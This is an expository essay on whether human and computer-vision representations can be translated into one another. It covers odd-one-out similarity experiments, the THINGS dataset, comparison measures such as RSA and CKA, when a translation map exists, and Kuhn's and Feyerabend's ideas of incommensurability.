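# Whether human and machine visual representations can be translated into one another

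## Human vision, machine vision and what each was shaped to do

People and computer vision models both turn an image into an internal code, which they use for everything they then do with the image. Evolution and development shaped the human code, while a training procedure shaped the model's. One way to compare the two is to show both systems three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. They often agree, as when both reliably pick the cake from a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) also describes a case where they disagree. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat. Lampinen and Greff attribute this to the models relying more on surface properties such as background colour and texture.

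The model's code may contain the fact that foxes and cats are both mammals, but with little weight, in which case a different weighting would produce the human answer. If the code does not contain that fact, no reweighting could produce that answer. The general question is whether some rule can convert one system's code for an image into the other's, and what the conversion would lose. Another question is whether the model is wrong about the cat or only applies a standard that people do not share.

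### From pixels to categories

A representation is the internal state that an image produces in a brain or a network and that later processing uses. In a network it is a list of numbers. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 that vision scientists still often use, holds 4,096 numbers per image in the layer just before its output. We can treat each list as a point in a space with 4,096 axes, called the network's representation space. Images that the network handles alike, such as two sheep, lie close together in this space, and images that it handles differently, such as a sheep and a cake, lie far apart. A feature is a property of images that the representation encodes, such as an edge, a texture or having wheels. It need not correspond to any single number on the list and is often a weighted mixture of many.

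Networks build features in stages, a progression called the feature hierarchy. The first layer computes weighted sums over small patches of pixel values, and training tends to turn these sums into detectors for edges and spots of colour. The next layers combine edge responses into curves, corners and textures, later ones combine those into parts such as an eye or a wheel, and the last layers respond to arrangements associated with whole categories. This is a textbook simplification, but the overall direction holds up. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, extracted the main dimensions from four depths of VGG-16 and had raters label them as visual ("round", "green") or semantic ("food-related"). Visual dimensions were most dominant in the early layers, and the semantic share was largest in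 the layer before the output. Even there, the visual and mixed dimensions outweighed the semantic ones, whereas the dimensions behind human judgments were mostly semantic. One of the network's animal-related dimensions also gave high values to cages and mesh.

Primates have a roughly comparable sequence, the ventral visual pathway, which runs from the primary visual cortex at the back of the head to the inferior temporal cortex on the underside of the brain. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) recorded people's brain activity along this pathway with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of neural activity millisecond by millisecond. Individual images were easiest to identify from activity in early visual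 cortex, and kinds of object from activity in higher areas. The timing also fits this sequence, as the MEG signal predicted responses in primary visual cortex within the first 100 milliseconds but in a face-selective area further along only from about 180. The parallel is loose because the brain, unlike VGG-16, also sends signals back down the pathway.

### The objectives

A system's objective is whatever selection or training rewarded it for doing well. Natural selection shaped human vision only through what animals did with their sight, such as finding food, avoiding predators, reaching for branches and telling friends from strangers. Development then tunes each person's visual system within a lifetime, partly through language. Because nobody specified an objective for human vision, any account of what human visual representations are for is a reconstruction. Hebart and colleagues confirmed,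 for example, that parts of the visual cortex respond differently to animate and inanimate things and to large and small ones. These differences matter for eating, fleeing and grasping, so the finding fits the reconstruction. It is only suggestive, however, because a system with a very different history might sort objects the same way.

For a model the objective is a formula. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, write the one for learning from labels as

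$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{c} y_{i,c}\,\log \hat{y}_{i,c}$$

where $\hat{y}_{i,c}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for image $i$, and $y_{i,c}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Training makes $\mathcal{L}$ small. Because of the zeros, only the probability of the correct label counts. A photograph of a terrier costs the network just as much if the misplaced probability goes to "spaniel" as if it goes to "lorry". The formula pays for separating the classes and has no term for how the classes relate to one another.

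Other objectives do without labels. SimCLR, a method from 2020, makes altered copies of each image by cropping it or shifting its colours and trains the network to give the copies matching codes:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_i),f(x_j))/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_i),f(x_k))/\tau)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's code for image $x$, $x_j$ is the altered copy of $x_i$, sim is a measure of similarity between codes, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the formula distinguishes near from far. The top of the fraction pulls the codes for the two views of one image together. The bottom pushes the image's code away from those of the other images in the comparison set, so a cat is pushed away from another cat as well as from a starfish. Masked-image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in from what remains visible, which rewards a code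 for keeping anything that helps the guess, including background and texture. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its own caption get similar codes and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. This encourages the image code to keep the things people mention in captions.

These incentives affect which images a model treats as similar. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the AligNet method for fitting models to human judgments, tested unmodified models on three kinds of odd-one-out question. When the answer depended on the boundary between two classes, a large image classifier matched the majority human choice 94% of the time, and people agreed with one another 89% of the time. When the three images came from broadly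 different categories, a smaller classifier of the same family scored 36%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, while agreement between people was 62%. That classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, as one would expect from a formula that ignores how classes relate. But labels cannot be the whole explanation. The best unmodified model, DINOv2, was trained without labels and still scored only 57% on the broad-category questions, and a 2024 study by Mahner and colleagues found that CLIP also leans towards visual properties, though less strongly.

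The objectives also overlap. An animal that must recognise a leopard in both shade and sunlight benefits from a representation that stays the same when the light changes. So does a classifier that must give photographs of the two scenes the same label, or a network that must match altered views of one image. Labels and captions come from people, so human categories enter a model with its training data. Takahashi and colleagues compare training on labels to being told what things are called, label-free training to what infants learn before they have words, and CLIP's training to hearing speech while looking around. They cite a CLIP-style model trained only on video and speech recorded by a camera on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. It learned to link words to objects and could extend the words to objects that were not in its training data.

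The effect of the choice of objective is less obvious than the formulas suggest. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the similarity patterns of 162 models into dimensions and counted how often each dimension recurred across models. Some recurred widely, and differences in objective did not explain which ones did. Untrained networks scored near the minimum, so some kind of training is needed to produce the shared dimensions. Models with more of these dimensions also better predicted both recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques and human similarity judgments.

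### Reading one code and inferring the other

A researcher can read every activation in a network for any image and get the same numbers each time. Mahner and colleagues calculated VGG-16's odd-one-out choices entirely from its activations for three images. For each pair of images, they multiplied the two lists of activations entry by entry and summed the products (the dot product). The pair with the largest sum counted as the most similar, and the remaining image was the odd one out. The researcher must still decide, for example, which layer to read and how to turn activations into similarities. Takahashi and colleagues compare codes by the angle between them, and the 2026 study of 162 models uses a function that decreases with squared distance.

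Nobody can read a human code in this way, though neural measures come closest. Electrodes record directly from neurons, but mostly in monkeys and from few cells at a time. Scanners cover a whole human brain, but each fMRI measurement pools the activity of a great many neurons, and the experiments take so many hours that few people take part. THINGS-data had three volunteers for fMRI and four for MEG. For behavioural measures, *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) describes how cognitive scientists treat people as black boxes and infer the representation from patterns of behaviour, which has the advantage that the same procedure works on a network. Behaviour other than similarity judgements can also be used. In the experiments behind *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people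 searched arrays for the one object that differed, and the researchers took the reciprocal of the search time as the perceptual distance between the two objects, so a quicker search meant a greater distance.

The two sorts of measure may reflect different things. Hebart and colleagues found that judged similarity corresponded to brain activity mostly in higher visual cortex, late in the pathway, and a considered judgment can draw on memory and general knowledge as well as sight. With the fox, the starfish and the cat, people may choose the starfish because of what they know about the animals once they have recognised them. In the 2024 study, Mahner and colleagues leave open whether the rapid recognition that comes first relies on visual properties, much as the models do. If it does, part of the gap between people and models in odd-one-out experiments comes from people's use of knowledge rather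 than from a difference in vision.

### The THINGS data

Most of the behavioural evidence comes from THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 nameable objects. Hebart and colleagues showed crowd workers three of the objects at a time and asked them to click on the odd one out. They told the workers to focus on the object but didn't say what should make one odd. The median answer took under three seconds. After dropping about 15% of the responses for signs of carelessness, they had 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people.

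The format has two advantages. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out that nobody has to interpret a rating scale. Zheng, Pereira and colleagues (2019) explain in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* that the third picture also supplies a context. A tomato may go with milk when the third item is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine. The drawback is that there are 1.06 billion possible triplets, and 4.7 million is less than half a percent of them.

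An embedding fills in the rest. It gives each object a list of non-negative numbers, $\mathbf{x}_i$, and predicts that people will pair objects $i$ and $j$, leaving out $k$, with probability

$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}}{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}+e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}+e^{\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}}$$

Hebart and colleagues started with 90 random numbers per object and adjusted them to make people's actual choices more probable. A penalty on the size of the numbers pushed most of them towards zero, so only a few dimensions describe any one object. They discarded dimensions that stayed negligible for every object. Since the result depends somewhat on the random start, they ran the procedure 72 times and kept the most reproducible version. It has 66 dimensions, most of them easy to name (animal-related, colourful, dessert). The embedding correctly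 predicts 64% of the judgments held back from the fitting. The noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much people differ, is about 68%.

### An average, and the product of a task

The embedding pools choices from 12,340 people without modelling who made which choice, so it does not show that they all share one representation. When different people judged the same triplet, an average of about 68% gave the most common answer, whereas people who saw the same triplet twice gave the same answer 86% of the time. Memory may have helped, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later, but the gap still suggests that people differ in stable ways that the embedding averages out. Any disagreement between a model and people has to be compared with this variation.

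The embedding also depends on the question people are asked, though small changes of wording may not matter. Mahner and colleagues told one group to focus on the object and another to focus on the whole image, and detected no difference in their choices. Changing the basis for the judgment did change the results in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (Kim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), in which separate groups of students judged 190 of the THINGS objects by appearance, by function, or by where one would find them. Given a parrot, a chick and a tractor, someone judging by kind pairs the two birds, while someone judging by setting should pair the chick with the tractor, because both belong on a farm. The resulting similarity patterns grouped by instruction, and it made little difference whether the students saw pictures or only words.

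Kim and colleagues then compared these patterns with electrical scalp recordings from other people who only viewed the pictures. The appearance pattern began to match the brain's response about 108 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The function pattern began to match at 160 to 184 milliseconds, depending on the experiment, and the setting pattern added almost nothing of its own. The human side of a comparison therefore depends on the instructions and, in neural data, on the moment of measurement. It also depends on the choice of pictures. *Core dimensions of human material perception* used 1.8 million triplet judgments of 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions. Many of these involved surface reflectance and texture, properties that play a small part when people compare a fox with a starfish.

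## What counts as a translation between two representations

A translation map is a rule that takes one system's code for an image and returns the other system's code for it. Many studies report a match between people and a model without providing such a rule. They make the weaker claim that both treat the same images as alike, or that both make the same choices. These tests can produce very different results for the same pair of systems.

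In an invented example, people and a model each judge how different pictures of a robin, a penguin, a jet and a glider are from one another. People group the two birds together and the two aircraft together. The model is influenced by backgrounds, and the robin, jet and glider all have sky behind them, so it groups those three and keeps the penguin apart.

| Pair | Human dissimilarity | Rank | Machine dissimilarity | Rank |
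|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, penguin | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Robin, jet | 0.80 | 4 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Robin, glider | 0.70 | 3 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Penguin, jet | 0.90 | 6 | 0.90 | 6 |
| Penguin, glider | 0.85 | 5 | 0.70 | 4 |
| Jet, glider | 0.30 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |

### From the same units to the same choices

Let $X$ be a table of the machine's codes, with one row per image and one column per unit, and let $Y$ be the same kind of table for people. A unit is anything that supplies one number per image, such as an artificial neuron, a recorded brain cell or a dimension of an embedding. For simplicity, assume that the tables have the same number of columns and that every column averages zero.

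The strictest claim is that the two systems have the same units in a different order. The test is how close the tables come when we may only reorder columns:

$$\min_{P}\lVert XP-Y\rVert_F$$

Here $P$ is a reordering, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This ignores only the numbering of the units. Taken literally, it fails even between two people, because the number of neurons in the neocortex can differ between them by up to a factor of two (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, 2025). To compare systems of different sizes, Khosla and Williams proposed a looser version in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), which lets a unit divide its match among several others.

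The next claim allows a rotation. The Procrustes distance is what remains after we have turned or reflected one cloud of points to fit the other as well as possible:

$$\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F$$

Researchers often also rescale the whole cloud first. Because $Q$ cannot stretch anything, it preserves the distances and angles between images, and the test ignores only how information is divided among the units. This may be harmless for networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that training from a typical random start is no more likely to produce one rotated version of the activations than another. But rotating the human embedding from the THINGS judgments would turn each column into a blend of dimensions such as "animal-related" and "dessert", even though it would preserve every dot product and hence every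 predicted choice. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* about word representations with interpretable axes, such as one that runs from "bright" to "dark".

A linear map can also stretch and squash. It predicts each human number as a weighted sum of the machine's numbers, and its score is the share of the variation in the human codes that the best weights $W$ reproduce:

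$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\min_{W}\lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}$$

Adding a constant to each sum makes the map affine. Both linear and affine maps ignore how much weight the machine gives to each of its features. This would help with the fox, the starfish and the cat if the model represents "mammal" even faintly. Kornblith and colleagues object that ignoring these weights discards meaningful information. Networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on their largest directions of variation, and a score that ignores scale cannot distinguish networks that match in those directions from networks that match only in minor ones.

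All of these tests line up one system's units with the other's. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids that step by comparing patterns of distance. For each system we compute a dissimilarity for every pair of images, usually one minus the correlation between their codes, and then take the Spearman (rank) correlation between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}=\rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\{D^{X}_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^{Y}_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

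*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses RSA to compare networks with human fMRI, electrode recordings from macaques and human similarity judgments, since the units of these systems do not correspond. RSA requires no fitting to the biological data. It uses only the order of the dissimilarities, and even a perfect score gives no rule for translating a new image's code from one system to another. Sucholutsky and colleagues acknowledge that RSA implicitly builds a shared space by describing each image through its distances from the others. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a similar method that compares similarities instead of ranked distances. Its linear form is $\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2\,/\,(\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F)$, which equals 1 when the codes are identical except for rotation and overall scale.

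Neighbour overlap looks only at the images closest to each one. If $N^{X}_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ images nearest to image $i$ in the machine's space, and $N^{Y}_k(i)$ the same for people, the score is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged over the $n$ images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{|N^{X}_k(i)\cap N^{Y}_k(i)|}{|N^{X}_k(i)\cup N^{Y}_k(i)|}$$

It ignores the order of the neighbours and everything further away.

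The weakest test is agreement in behaviour, for instance the share of triplets in which both systems pick the same odd one out. It doesn't measure how either system arrives at its answer. Klabunde and colleagues note that two networks can give similar outputs from dissimilar representations, and that high agreement may only mean the inputs were easy.

These tests cannot all be ranked by strictness. If two codes match after a rotation, they also match in straight-line distances, neighbours and odd-one-out choices. A perfect linear map guarantees none of these matches, because it can stretch the space. Two systems can share every nearest neighbour and still disagree about the odd one out among three images that lie far apart.

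### Six scores for four images

In the example, the two rankings differ by 4, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 0 places, going down the table. The squares of these differences add up to 22, so the RSA score is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 22}{6\,(6^2-1)} = 0.37$$

Despite what looks like modest agreement, the two systems match on only one of the four nearest neighbours (the jet's) and one of the four possible triplets (penguin, jet and glider, where both reject the penguin). Guessing would be expected to match one in three on either test. Both sets of dissimilarities can also be represented as straight-line distances between four points in three-dimensional space. Represented this way, they have a linear CKA of 0.49. The best rotation with rescaling reproduces 51% of the variation in the human positions, and the best affine map reproduces 100%.

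The perfect score is not evidence that the two systems are related. An affine map from a three-dimensional machine code to one human coordinate has three weights and a constant, and four images give four equations. If the four points do not all lie in one plane, these equations always have an exact solution, even if people had grouped the penguin with the jet or someone had filled in the human column at random. To learn anything about the two systems, we have to test the map on a fifth image, such as an ostrich.

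The problem does not go away with more images, because real codes contain many numbers per image. VGG-16's code has 4,096, so an affine map could fit any human data for one photograph of each of the 1,854 THINGS objects, provided that the codes are in general position. Kornblith and colleagues prove a related result. If a similarity score is unchanged by every invertible linear map, it is the same for all representations that have as many independent units as there are images. Researchers therefore penalise large weights (ridge regression) and test the map on images not used to fit it, as *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) does when it predicts fMRI signals from model features.

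Measures also disagree on real data. According to *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), researchers have not settled on one because there is no outside standard for a good similarity score. The choice of measure can change which models appear most like the brain, according to work cited in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). A claim that two systems "match" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

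### When a translation map exists

Suppose we set aside how simple the map is and ask only whether there is one. Write $m(x)$ for the machine's code for image $x$ and $h(x)$ for the person's. A map $T$ with $T(m(x))=h(x)$ for every image in some set exists exactly when, for any two images $x$ and $x'$ in the set,

$$m(x)=m(x') \;\Rightarrow\; h(x)=h(x')$$

A translation $T$ from the machine's codes to the person's codes exists exactly when any two images that the machine codes alike are also coded alike by the person. The condition is necessary because $T$ returns one output for each input. If the machine gave two images the same code and the person gave them different codes, $T$ would have to return both of the person's codes for a single input. The condition is also sufficient, because we can define $T$ by choosing, for each machine code that occurs, any image that produces it and returning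 the person's code for that image. The person gives the same code to every image with that machine code, so the choice of image doesn't affect the result.

So a map can merge images that the first system distinguishes, but it can never separate images that the first system has merged. It follows that translation can work in one direction only. Imagine a model that converts every photograph to shades of grey before processing it. It gives a red apple and an otherwise identical green apple of the same brightness the same code. A person does not, so no map can turn this model's codes into the person's. The reverse map may well exist, because it only has to discard colour, provided that the person's code keeps all the differences in brightness that the model uses. For an ordinary colour model the difficulty may lie in that reverse direction, since changes to pixels that are too small for anyone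 to see can change the model's code and leave the person's as it was. (Vision scientists call different images that a system codes alike metamers.)

The exact condition is too strict for real people, whose responses to the same picture vary from one viewing to the next. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) give an information-based version that allows for this noise. A code $Z_1$ can replace a code $Z_2$ on a task $Y$ when $I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)=0$, meaning that $Z_2$ adds no information about the answer once $Z_1$ is known. Two codes are equivalent for the task only if this holds in both directions. Their example of a one-way case is a single network layer, which maps its input to its output but often discards information, so no map leads back.

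This version also allows partial translation. Almudévar and Ortega show that two codes that are equivalent for a detailed task are also equivalent for any coarser task whose answers follow from the detailed ones. For example, codes that carry the same information about a bird's species must carry the same information about whether it is a penguin. The reverse does not hold, so a map that can separate birds from aircraft may not be able to tell a robin from a wren.

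The direction of the mapping also matters in practice. Thobani and colleagues compared several networks with fMRI responses in higher visual areas, using ridge regression in both directions. The networks predicted the brain responses about equally well, but the brain responses predicted some networks much better than others. The better-predicted networks were trained with a constraint on how their units are laid out in space, and earlier work had also found such networks more brain-like. A test that only predicts the brain from a model cannot penalise the model for features that the brain lacks, because the map can give those features no weight. The reverse test can miss features that the brain does encode, because they may be encoded in a form too fine for the scanner to detect. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that incomplete recordings may affect the test.

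### The triviality objection

Many networks keep nearly everything about the image in their early layers. Suppose that a code keeps all of it, so that no two images share a code. The existence condition then holds automatically, and we can even say what the map is:

$$T = h\circ m^{-1}$$

If any map counts as a translation, a successful one shows only that the machine's code still contains the image. The map could recover the image from the code and then compute how human vision would represent it. This would work equally well from raw pixel values, or from a network with random weights that lost no information, so success doesn't depend on how the machine represents objects such as robins or jets.

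Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved a result of this kind in a neighbouring field in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). Researchers in that field try to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm by finding a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's intermediate steps. They usually test the map by copying part of the internal state from one input into the processing of another and checking whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. If the map may be arbitrarily complex, then under a few assumptions any network that solves the task matches any algorithm that solves it. One assumption is that no two inputs share an internal state, which corresponds to a visual code that keeps the whole image.

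Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting, and the proof does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But they also trained maps and tested them on held-out sentences. The task was to read about one person giving something to another and name the recipient. Only the two larger language models in the comparison had learned to do this. Yet flexible maps achieved a perfect match between the algorithm and models of every size whose weights were still random. In the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after training was complete.

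Testing on new examples is therefore necessary but not enough. It exposes a map that has memorised its training data, like the affine map for the four pictures, but not one that has learned to perform the computation itself. It is less clear how seriously this threatens comparisons with human vision. The algorithm in the language experiment had one intermediate step with two possible values, so the map had little to learn. A map would have to learn a good deal of visual processing to recompute human similarity judgments from a random code, and the available human data may be too sparse for that. The danger should grow as datasets become larger and maps more powerful.

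The purpose of the map also matters. If most of the predictive accuracy comes from the map rather than the model's representation, that may not matter to someone who only wants to predict how people will judge a new image, but it should matter a great deal to someone who wants to know how the model represents the image or whether the model resembles people.

### Which restrictions are principled

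The natural remedy is to limit the map, but the verdict then depends on the limit. Almudévar and Ortega make this explicit with a measure called usable information:

$$\text{usable information}=e_{\text{blind}}-e_{\text{code}}$$

Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of allowed predictors. Let $e_{\text{blind}}$ be the lowest average error that any of them can reach when guessing the answer to a task without seeing the code, and let $e_{\text{code}}$ be the lowest with the code. Two codes may differ for linear predictors but be equivalent for more powerful ones. Whether a code can be translated therefore depends on $\mathcal V$, and we need a reason for choosing $\mathcal V$ other than the score it produces.

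Researchers usually choose linear maps, and two arguments support this choice. A network's next layer starts by taking weighted sums, so a linear map picks out what the network could readily use. A linear map can also add little structure that the original representation lacks. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, take the success of simple linear maps between separately trained systems as a sign that those systems organise their contents in nearly the same way. I think this inference is reasonable when the images far outnumber the map's weights, and much weaker otherwise.

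However, a linear map does not guarantee a genuine translation. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features of a network into an imitation of the variable researchers were looking for. If a linear map fails to find the variable, the network may still encode it in a non-linear form. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also warns that models fitted with many parameters, including the linear ones common in neuroscience, can hide important differences between systems.

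The proposal from Thobani and colleagues seems to me the best motivated. People's brains differ, so predicting one person's responses from another's already requires some conversion. The proposal is to find the strictest set of maps that makes these predictions as accurately as possible, then use only that set to map between a model and a brain, in both directions. The model then has to match people's brains as well as they match one another.

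The first test used networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Matching individual units was too strict to recognise the same layer in two networks as the same. Linear regression did only moderately well. The best map undid the network's activation function (the non-linear step that follows each weighted sum), applied a linear map and then reapplied the function. A more flexible map, a seven-layer network, predicted responses hardly any better and made layers harder to tell apart.

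When tested on people's fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs, ridge regression, a linear method, predicted one person's responses from another's most accurately and separated brain areas most clearly. This is a better reason than convenience to use linear maps, at least for this kind of data. But it doesn't rule out the need for a more flexible map between people, because 1,000 photographs were too few to test a very flexible one, and the coarse resolution of fMRI may have hidden the effect of the non-linear step.

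For similarity judgments, the equivalent standard would be whatever reweighting turns one person's judgments into another's. If people differ mainly in how much weight they give to colour or kind, a translation between a model and a person should be allowed to adjust those weights and little else. The THINGS embedding cannot provide this standard because it pools its participants' choices.

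## Whether the two are incommensurable

A map might predict human codes from machine codes very well even if the machine's features had no human equivalents and nobody could say what they mean. Philosophers call two bodies of thought incommensurable when they lack a common measure or vocabulary that could state both without loss. Whether the term applies to people and vision models depends on how strictly we define it.

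### What Kuhn and Feyerabend meant

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry, where it describes lengths such as the side and diagonal of a square: no unit of length goes a whole number of times into both. We can still compare the two lengths, since the diagonal is $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.414) times as long as the side. In 1962 the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each applied the word to rival scientific theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes how their accounts differed and changed.

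Kuhn first used the word broadly, for all the changes in problems, standards, concepts and even perception that come with a scientific revolution. His later version is narrower. Translation fails between small groups of interdefined terms, because two theories sort the same things into kinds in conflicting ways. Kuhn explained the conflict with a no-overlap principle. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of things that two kind terms of one theory refer to, then

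$$A\cap B=\varnothing \quad\text{or}\quad A\subseteq B \quad\text{or}\quad B\subseteq A$$

Kinds in a single vocabulary are either separate, like dogs and cats, or nested, like dogs and animals. Ptolemy's astronomy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, whereas Copernicus's counted the earth but not the sun. Both counted Mars, so the two sets of planets overlap without either containing the other, and Ptolemy's vocabulary has no place for the Copernican term as an additional kind. "Planets orbit the sun" is incoherent in Ptolemaic terms, because the sun is itself a planet in that system.

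Feyerabend called two theories incommensurable when neither can be deduced from the other and no prediction of one can agree with or contradict a prediction of the other. This happens because the same words mean different things in each theory. For an Aristotelian, "the ball fell down" means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, while for a Newtonian it means that gravity pulled the ball towards the centre of the earth. This sense of the term does not apply directly to visual codes, because they are not sets of sentences and have no deductive consequences. Kuhn's sense fits better, since both people and models sort images.

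Two systems can differ a great deal without being incommensurable. If a model has the same features as people but weights them differently, as may be the case with the fox, the starfish and the cat, the same vocabulary describes both. A translation may also exist but be hard to find, for instance because the human data are sparse. Lost information is also a separate problem from incommensurability. Colour cannot be recovered from the codes of the imagined model that turns every photograph grey, but ordinary words can describe the differences in brightness, which are all that the model registers.

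Philosophers differ on whether incommensurable things can be compared. Sankey's *Incommensurability* (2006) defines the relation as "incomparability, or limited comparability". Kuhn repeatedly denied that it implies incomparability, and Feyerabend described how an experiment could favour one incommensurable theory over another. Einstein used the kinetic theory to predict the random movement of small particles in a fluid, which the older thermodynamics could not explain. This counted in favour of the kinetic theory, even though Feyerabend held that the two theories' predictions could not formally contradict each other.

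Kuhn also came to separate translation from understanding. Aristotle's word for motion covered growth and decay as well as movement from place to place, and modern physics has no equivalent. A historian can still learn to use the word as Aristotle did and keep it apart from the modern one, as a bilingual person keeps two languages apart.

### An argument from different objectives

The case for calling human and machine vision incommensurable has three premises:

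1. Different objectives shaped the two systems.
2. A feature's role under its system's objective fixes what the feature means.
3. No neutral vocabulary can state both sets of features.

If all three hold, neither system's terms can state the other's features.

Premise 1 is true, but the objectives overlap, not least because many models learn from human labels or captions. Cappelen and Dever add in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that people build classifiers to draw distinctions that matter to people, such as ducks from other things or malignant tumours from benign ones. They describe such systems as fundamentally different from us but not alien. However, a network could separate the tumours using properties of the scan that no doctor looks at, so agreement with doctors about the classes doesn't show that it uses the same features.

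The comparison of 162 models by Mahner and colleagues suggested that different objectives can also produce the same feature. Premise 1 therefore supports the conclusion only together with premise 2, that even matching features would differ in meaning if they served different ends.

### Meaning from role or from position

Taken literally, premise 2 is too strong. It implies that no feature of a label-trained classifier could mean the same as any feature of a SimCLR network, because the two have different objectives. The same would follow for a botanist and a toddler if they use what they see of a leaf for different purposes. A defender could say that only a broad role such as recognising objects matters, but people and many models share that role.

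Premise 2 is also only one theory of what gives a state its meaning. Philosophers call such theories metasemantic, and Cappelen and Dever discuss several rivals that appeal to speakers' intentions, social conventions or causal links with the world. On a simple causal theory, a feature is about whatever property normally produces it. Wheels could then give people and a network features with the same meaning, whatever each system went on to do with them. (What makes a code correct or mistaken is a related dispute, which comes up in the next section.)

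In the 1980s, the philosopher of mind Paul Churchland proposed another alternative, state-space semantics, which ties the content of a state to its position in a similarity space. A code represents a fox partly because it lies close to the codes for dogs and wolves and far from those for starfish and lorries. On this view, a system's objective affects content only through the arrangement it produces, so two systems with different objectives could share contents if they arranged their codes similarly.

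Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that a position makes sense only relative to a set of axes. Before we can say that two people's codes occupy the same position, we need a reason to think that their spaces have the same axes. If the axes are individual neurons, no two brains share a space. If we identify the axes by what they represent, such as redness or size, we have assumed the notion of shared content that the theory was supposed to explain. Fodor and Lepore thought that requiring only similar positions, instead of identical ones, did not help, because similarity also requires common axes.

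Laakso and Cottrell (1998) replied in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that we should compare systems by the distances between their codes. Suppose one network has 3 hidden units (units between the input and the output) and another has 10. Their codes are points in spaces of 3 and 10 dimensions, so there is no sensible way to pair off the axes. But we can still measure the distance between the codes for each pair of inputs in both networks, then compare the two lists of distances. Representational similarity analysis later made this idea standard in neuroscience.

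Laakso and Cottrell tested the idea on networks that learned a single categorisation task by backpropagation, the usual method of adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors. The networks received the input patterns in different ways and had different numbers of hidden units, but they still developed similar representations in those units. Networks can therefore have similar contents, in Churchland's sense, without having the same axes, and we can measure the similarity without deciding what any axis represents.

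This answers the objection about axes well, but it is weaker evidence against premise 2. All the networks learned the same task, so someone who thinks the objective fixes meaning would have expected them to have similar arrangements. The more relevant test is whether networks with different objectives do too.

The distances between codes also don't show what the codes represent, since a space of tastes could in principle have the same arrangement as a space of colours. Laakso and Cottrell could compare corresponding distances because they knew which input had produced which code. If we had only the two arrangements, we would face a version of the inverted spectrum, the puzzle about whether one person's red might be another's green.

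### Shared images and Quine's rabbit

People and vision models respond to the same photographs, so a researcher can describe a machine feature by pointing to the images that raise its value most and then ask people what they see in them. This seems to provide at least the beginnings of the neutral vocabulary that, according to premise 3, does not exist.

The history of science offers some further support. Votsis, in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, compares how scientists revise concepts with how engineers select features for networks. One of his examples is caloric, a special matter that earlier scientists identified with heat. Caloric doesn't exist, but its supporters were right that heating a body raises its internal pressure and makes it expand, and modern physics keeps that relation even though it has dropped the term. Votsis also treats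 the modern concept of a planet as continuous with Ptolemy's, with the earth added and the sun and moon removed. Kuhn took the same change as a model case of failed translation. Votsis describes which objects were reclassified, but Kuhn would reply that the word is also tied to different laws in the two theories.

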